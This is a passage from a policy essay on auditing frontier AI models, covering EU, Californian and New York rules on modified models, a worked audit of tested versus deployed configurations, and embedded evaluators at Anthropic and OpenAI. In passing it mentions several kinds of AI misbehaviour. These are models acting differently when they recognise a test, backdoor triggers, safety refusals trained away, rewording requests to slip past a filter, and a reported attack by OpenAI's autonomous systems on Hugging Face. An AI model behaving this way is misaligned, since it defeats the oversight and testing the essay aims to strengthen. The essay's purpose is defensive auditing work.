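The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, listing them in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but it seems not to have published them yet. CERRE called them forthcoming in June, and the late-November news in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was about a draft of another item on the same list, a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights.

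CERRE wants the guidelines to list changes that do and do not count, grouped by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the people in charge. It also suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial one, but it wants routine updates to stay outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and they would benefit from a lenient rule. However, the periodic check would make the regime stricter, and it addresses a real weakness.

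The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported. The Commission can now demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

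According to Uuk, the Commission has started by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessments and security in response. The last question is close to a request for a change record. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. Without that ability, the one-third rule depends on figures that outsiders cannot check.

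Law firms disagree about the date of the guidelines that contain this rule. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's update gives both 18 July 2026 and 28 April 2026, probably by mistake rather than because the Commission revised the guidelines. The official text carries the 2025 date, as does its download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The compute threshold Mayer Brown describes also matches the 2025 text. The Commission has said it will review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it.

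### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

Two American states use similar words for a different purpose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A developer with annual revenue above $500 million also has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

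The statute does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a modification is big enough to require a new report. As with safety claims in system cards, an auditor can check only whether the company followed its own rule.

Amendments in 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. The Act uses almost the same phrase and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law has a numerical test, like the EU's one-third rule, for deciding when a modification is substantial.

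Both states use compute to decide which models their laws cover, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. M would have 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations after the extra training, so neither law would cover it yet. Another 2 × 10²⁵ would put it above the threshold. A developer's further training can therefore bring an old model under California's law for the first time. Under EU law, the same training would not create a new model, and M's developer would keep the duties it already had.

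### What a compute threshold misses

The one-third rule can miss a small amount of training that has a large effect on safety. Suppose an outsider fine-tunes M on ten million tokens of harmful answers until it stops refusing. By the same formula, this takes 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/800,000 of the threshold. Like the developers' old compute triggers, the rule also misses changes that take no training, such as a weaker filter or lower precision.

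The threshold can also cover changes that make little difference to risk. A company that uses 40% of M's original compute to teach it more languages becomes a provider with full systemic-risk duties, even if the result is no more dangerous than M.

The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. In its FAQ, it defends the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without heavy regulation. A small company that adapts a model for tax advice can tell in minutes that it has used far less than a third of the original compute, but it might need weeks and outside help to show that it had not significantly changed the model's systemic risk. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, since the compute needed to train on a given amount of data grows with model size.

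The original provider is also responsible for some of the risk from modifications below the threshold. The Commission makes those who carry out large modifications responsible partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how that much training will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller, more predictable changes. A developer that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk should therefore assume that someone will train away its refusals, and test what the model can do without them. This division of work is reasonable, but it doesn't require anyone to test the particular modified copy that thousands of people may download.

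Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The threshold of a third of the original compute is only indicative, although the FAQ says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed it. The Commission could therefore pursue someone who removed M's refusals with a tiny amount of training. A modifier would have trouble predicting this, since the guidelines contain no example of a small modification that counts. Adding a few such examples would deal with the worst cases without requiring a risk assessment from the tax adviser.

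A compute threshold is easier to defend as a way to decide who is responsible for a model than as a way to decide when to test it again. A company needs to know before it starts training whether it will become a provider, and compute is one of the few things it can estimate in advance. For retesting, the developer can measure the model's behavior after the change. The European rules mostly follow this division, since the Code's grounds for a new assessment include tools, safeguards and incidents that involve no training. The Commission currently expects few modifiers to cross the one-third threshold and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

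## What a full reconciliation would require of a developer

Whatever a changed model's legal status, someone must check whether its old test results still apply. In a reconciliation, an auditor does this by comparing the configuration used in safety testing (as-tested), item by item, with the one that users reach (as-deployed). Every difference must be explained, approved or corrected.

### A reconciliation of M

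Suppose an auditor reconciles M on 1 October, four months after its release. The developer ran most of its safety tests on configuration C1, so C1's manifest is the as-tested one. The auditor builds the as-deployed manifest from the files and settings on a random sample of servers, because the ledger records only what the developer believes is running. Most users now reach configuration C9. In a trial, 5% of chatbot users reach C10, which differs from C9 only in its system prompt.

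Nine of the 13 rows in C1's manifest are unchanged. Four of these matches are exact because the items have hashes, and the other five rely on version labels or written descriptions. The remaining four rows differ, and the service also has a tool that C1 lacked.

| Item | As tested | As deployed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Root hash 7c1e | Root hash 52ab | Identical |
| Inference budget | 20,000 tokens | 12,000 tokens | Covered by an argument |
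| System prompt | c3b2 | c3b2, or e05c for 5% of chatbot users | Approved variance |
| Cache precision | 16-bit | 8-bit | Retest |
| Paper search | None | Searches a database of scientific papers | Withdraw the claim about virus experiments |

The developer repackaged the weights in August so that servers would start faster, and this changed every hash. The auditor loads the old and new files, compares all 400 billion numbers and finds no differences, so the new format does not affect any test result. The auditor can make this comparison only because the developer kept the old files.

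The developer cut the inference budget to save money. With less time to reason, M should be no better at dangerous tasks than the tested version, so the old scores are still an upper bound. The effect on refusals is less obvious, because a model may need time to work out that a request is harmful. The auditor checks the saved transcripts and finds that M never used more than 3,100 tokens in any of the 1,000 refusal tests. M is not told its limit, so the lower limit would not have changed any of those answers.

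Variance V-12 allows the developer to try prompt e05c on 5% of chatbot users until 15 October. The auditor confirms that about 5% of chatbot requests have C10's stamp and that the developer tested C10 in every supported language.

Engineers had switched to the 8-bit cache in July and called the change minor because they expected it to affect only cost. The auditor asks for new refusal tests because lower cache precision has made other models comply with more harmful requests. M refuses 968 of 1,000 harmful requests through the chatbot and 961 through the API, both above the required 950. The developer ran these tests on C9 itself, so they also cover any interaction between the changes.

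The paper search is the most serious difference. At release, the developer claimed that M was worse than specialists at planning virus experiments, but it had tested a version that could not look up published methods. Testing a version with paper search and without refusals would take about eight weeks. Until then, the developer has to switch off paper search or withdraw the claim. It withdraws the claim and, because it can no longer rule out specialist-level ability, adds the safeguards it would use for a model that had it.

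The auditor's statement has to identify exactly what it covers. In March, METR (2026) did this with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed two dated versions of the report separately and promised another review if the public version differed in ways that materially affected its opinions. The auditor of M could sign this:

> We compared M's tested configuration, C1, with those in service on 1 October, C9 and C10. We inspected 277 of 2,000 servers at random, which gave us a 95% chance of finding a fault present on 1% of them. We found five differences and resolved them as listed. Tests completed on 8 October support the claim that M, in configuration C9, refuses at least 95% of harmful requests through the chatbot and the API. We support the same claim for C10, through the chatbot, until 15 October. The developer has withdrawn its claim about virus experiments.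 We did not judge whether the tests were difficult enough, and we could not inspect the outside company's web search. Our support for a claim lapses when the developer changes any listed item that could affect it, and on 31 March at the latest. We signed this statement on 9 October, and the developer removed nothing from our findings.

### What the developer has to supply

The auditor needed the following records and access to do this work. For most of them, the developer could publish one part and should show the other only to the auditor.

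| Record or access | Public | Auditor only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Each claim and the result needed to support it | Details that would help someone build a weapon |
| Manifests | List of items and a signed, dated root hash | Prompts, filter files, routing rules and settings |
| Test records | Date and configuration for each published result | Test prompts, transcripts, test software and discarded runs |
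| Ledger | When each configuration entered and left service | Traffic shares, change records and variances |
| Servers | How many the auditor inspected and how many were wrong | The full list, and permission to choose and inspect any server |
| Requests | Configuration identifier in each API response | A sample of requests, answers and seeds for replay |
| Tested version | How long the developer will keep it | A copy that still runs |

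The public column would let a customer trace an answer to the safety tests of the version that produced it. Abraham and Bucknall found this impossible at all nine developers they studied. The customer would still depend on the auditor to confirm that the identifiers were accurate.

Putting a configuration identifier on every request probably takes the most engineering. Keeping the tested version is much easier. M's 8-bit weights take up about 400 gigabytes, so 50 complete versions would need only 20 terabytes. A developer that is not ready for the other steps should at least keep the tested weights, since it can improve its records later but cannot recover weights it has deleted.

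The auditor also needs to question the engineers who run the service. A change record might give "cost" as the reason for the new cache setting, while the engineer who made the change remembers that one type of chip kept running out of memory. The auditor would then know to check the servers with that chip first.

### Who could do the work

Outside evaluators began working inside two developers this autumn. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them.

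OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the organizations published their own terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Published scope |
|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Adherence to safety practices and commitments, incidents, and the alignment of models and training processes |
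| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs by examining the inside of the model |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitoring |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect behavior such as deception |

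None of these scopes includes checking that the deployed version matches the tested one. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". Transluce comes closest to a functional audit, since it will review the tests and may publish results only about released models. But it has six weeks, access to a handful of models, and no stated role in inspecting the servers that customers use.

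METR's role at Anthropic has the most room for such a check. The wording in the table comes from a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). To verify Anthropic's promise to report noteworthy changes to its safeguards, METR would almost certainly have to compare the latest Risk Report with the running service, so a partial reconciliation would fit its role. METR's first major assessment there was instead about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

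The evaluators have good reasons to look elsewhere first. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally, long before release. A reconciliation of the public service would miss these risks too. To cover them, the developer would have to include internal versions in its ledger and give each one a manifest.

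Brundage and colleagues propose audits of a whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. Their plan comes closest to including a reconciliation, because it calls for automated monitoring of "configuration drift" between deeper reviews. It has four assurance levels, ranging from the first, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the fourth, where they can rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

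The worked example would give more assurance than a review of documents, because the auditor chose the servers. It would not give the highest level of assurance, because a determined developer could leave some servers off the list. An audit based only on a company's report would give much less assurance. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic required no redactions, but reviewers who rely only on a company's report cannot tell what is on its servers.

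Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The social ties matter less for a reconciliation than for a judgment about misalignment, because a second team can repeat a hash comparison and should get the same answer. The lack of independent authority matters equally for both, because an auditor who loses access to the servers cannot finish.

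A team from two organizations might therefore work well. A firm that already audits computer systems could compare the manifests and inspect the servers, and specialists in AI evaluation could judge the arguments and the retests. Brundage and colleagues suggest such consortia for audits that need several kinds of expertise. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited, and they want a separate body to oversee the auditors.

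OpenAI's present terms would make a reconciliation slow. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if Apollo's team is contacted by an employee who is not on a pre-approved list, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where engineers might discuss a hurried change to a filter. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

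### Published hashes, recorded tests and escrow

A public proposal with three parts would rely less on the auditor's access. Developers would put a hash in each model's name, record their safety tests in protected hardware, and deposit a copy of the deployed system for later release. Trying the proposal on M shows which parts would work.

If the hash covered only the weight files, C1 would have had a name like M-7c1e. That name would have stayed the same in June, when a new filter missed Portuguese requests for help with weapons, but changed in August, when the developer repackaged the same weights. A hash of every manifest item that might affect behavior would also have changed in June, and a note in the ledger could explain the August change. The proposal also calls for answers that anyone can reproduce exactly, but outsiders cannot replay anything until they have the weights. Before then,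 they would need an auditor, hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof.

Running the safety tests in an attested environment would produce a complete transcript that the developer could not edit. The developer could not leave failures out of a recorded test, but could still run unrecorded tests first. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests on average would typically score about 96.3% in the best of 20 tests with 1,000 new prompts each. The auditor could prevent this by choosing the prompts after the developer has committed to a hash of the configuration, and allowing only one attempt.

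An independent organization would hold an exact copy of the deployed system in escrow and release it under conditions set in advance. One suggested condition is that public models have already overtaken it on every risk that developers track. Anyone could then check the hash and rerun the old tests. The prospect of these checks would give the developer a strong reason not to publish false results.

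The deterrent is useful, but the check might come years after people relied on the model. Someone would also have to judge whether public models have overtaken M on every risk, and a dispute over a single category could postpone the release indefinitely. The release could expose design secrets that the developer still uses, or parts of an old filter that remain in the current one. The developer should probably never make public the version of M without refusals, which it used for its virus test.

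An escrow that only approved auditors can open would avoid most of these problems and still protect against deletion. Each extra copy gives thieves another target, so the escrow holder would need security as good as the developer's. Private escrow looks like the better choice for a reconciliation, and public release could come later for models that have become harmless by comparison.

### Pace, secrecy and cost

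Most of a reconciliation consists of comparing two lists, which software can do in minutes at every release. If several models share a filter and serving software, the auditor can also inspect those parts once for all of them. Tests for dangerous abilities take longer. On 18 November Google released its fourth model in seven weeks. At that pace, an eight-week test of one model would still be running when the next few came out, and a developer could reasonably object that a full audit of each would be out of date by the time it was finished. A developer that releases models faster than it can test them for dangerous abilities will have to publish fewer claims about them.

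Urgent fixes should not wait for an auditor, but the auditor's support for the affected claims is suspended until the tests are complete. The auditor can later check how often the developer used the emergency procedure, since a team that reports an emergency every week is probably avoiding the normal procedure.

Developers also have real secrets to protect. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing and training. Withholding this information can leave readers with a conclusion and little of the evidence for it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this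 had happened, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

A developer has to disclose less confidential information for a reconciliation than for an assessment of research speed. The auditor needs to know whether the tested weights are the ones in service, but not how the developer trained M, and a competitor would learn very little from a finding such as "the cache settings differ". The contract should let the auditor publish the finding for every row, even if the developer can redact the details. A detailed public ledger could still reveal unannounced experiments, so the developer might publish entries for small trials a few weeks late.

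Filters need more care because someone who has a copy of M's filter and knows that it blocks requests scoring above 0.8 can reword a request until it scores 0.79. The developer should keep the filter file and the blocking score private, and add a random string to the settings before publishing any hash of them. The auditor should publish a finding such as "misses requests in Portuguese" only after the developer has fixed the fault, so that attackers don't get early notice.

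The cost depends mainly on how many tests the developer has to repeat. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI involves six people for four months, or 24 person-months. If two auditors could reconcile M in a month, the comparison itself would take two person-months, a twelfth as much. That figure is a guess and assumes the records already exist. Retests could cost far more, especially for agents, which combine a model with other software. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned in October that assessing a complete agent is expensive, EconoTimes reports. Testing only the model would save money but leave out the other software that users get.

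How an auditor is paid also affects its independence. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing, equipment and workspace. That may work for a nonprofit's six-week pilot, but regular audits of many developers would need steady funding, perhaps from a common fund so that no auditor depends on the company it audits.

The most serious objection is that a developer could pass with perfect records and weak tests. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about whether the alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might have behaved differently when it recognized a test. If so, the released model could behave worse than the results suggest even if every hash matched.

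A reconciliation cannot fix poor tests, so the auditor's statement should report whether the versions match separately from how good the tests are. Brundage and colleagues also worry about audits becoming a "checkbox exercise" and want auditors to set their own measures instead of just confirming the company's.

Good records can also strengthen other evidence. METR wrote that it was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are evidence about the configurations in service at the time, including their filters. If Anthropic later loosened a filter, anyone relying on that evidence would need the configuration records to judge how much of it still applied.

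### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, used Claude under contract with Anthropic, and a dispute over the terms ended in court.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology of the dispute. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 26 February, Anthropic refused to accept such a term. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

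On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority held that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that continuing to integrate Claude into its information systems "presented a statutorily covered national-security risk". It accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The ruling concerned whether the department had enough support for its decision, not whether Anthropic had tampered with a model. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

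Acceptance audits could have dealt with part of that risk. Suppose the department ran a fixed copy of a model on computers it controlled, and its contract required approval for every update. A physical audit at delivery would show that the copy was the tested one, and daily hash checks would show that it had not changed. The supplier could not then alter the model without the department's knowledge. Audits give weaker protection with a hosted model, because a change that lasts an hour could disrupt an operation before anyone inspects a server.

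The department would also need evidence of what the supplier had trained the model to do. It could write its own requirements and test the model on 10,000 military tasks. If the model never refused or sabotaged one, the department could be 95% confident that the rate of refusal or sabotage on similar tasks was below about 0.03%. But a model could be trained to misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase, and the tests would miss this unless they happened to include that phrase. The department would need this evidence again for every new version, since it would still depend on the supplier for updates.

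No audit could have settled the disagreement over permitted uses, because a model could match its documents exactly and pass every test while its contract prohibited what the customer wanted to do. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to those contract terms rather than to Anthropic's speech.

*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, objects that the ruling broadens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. If the ability to influence a model were enough by itself, almost every hosted model would count as a supply chain risk. Other suppliers could respond by offering fixed copies under the customer's control, with an audit at each update. The customer would then have to approve and install urgent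 safety fixes itself, and would keep running a faulty version until it did.
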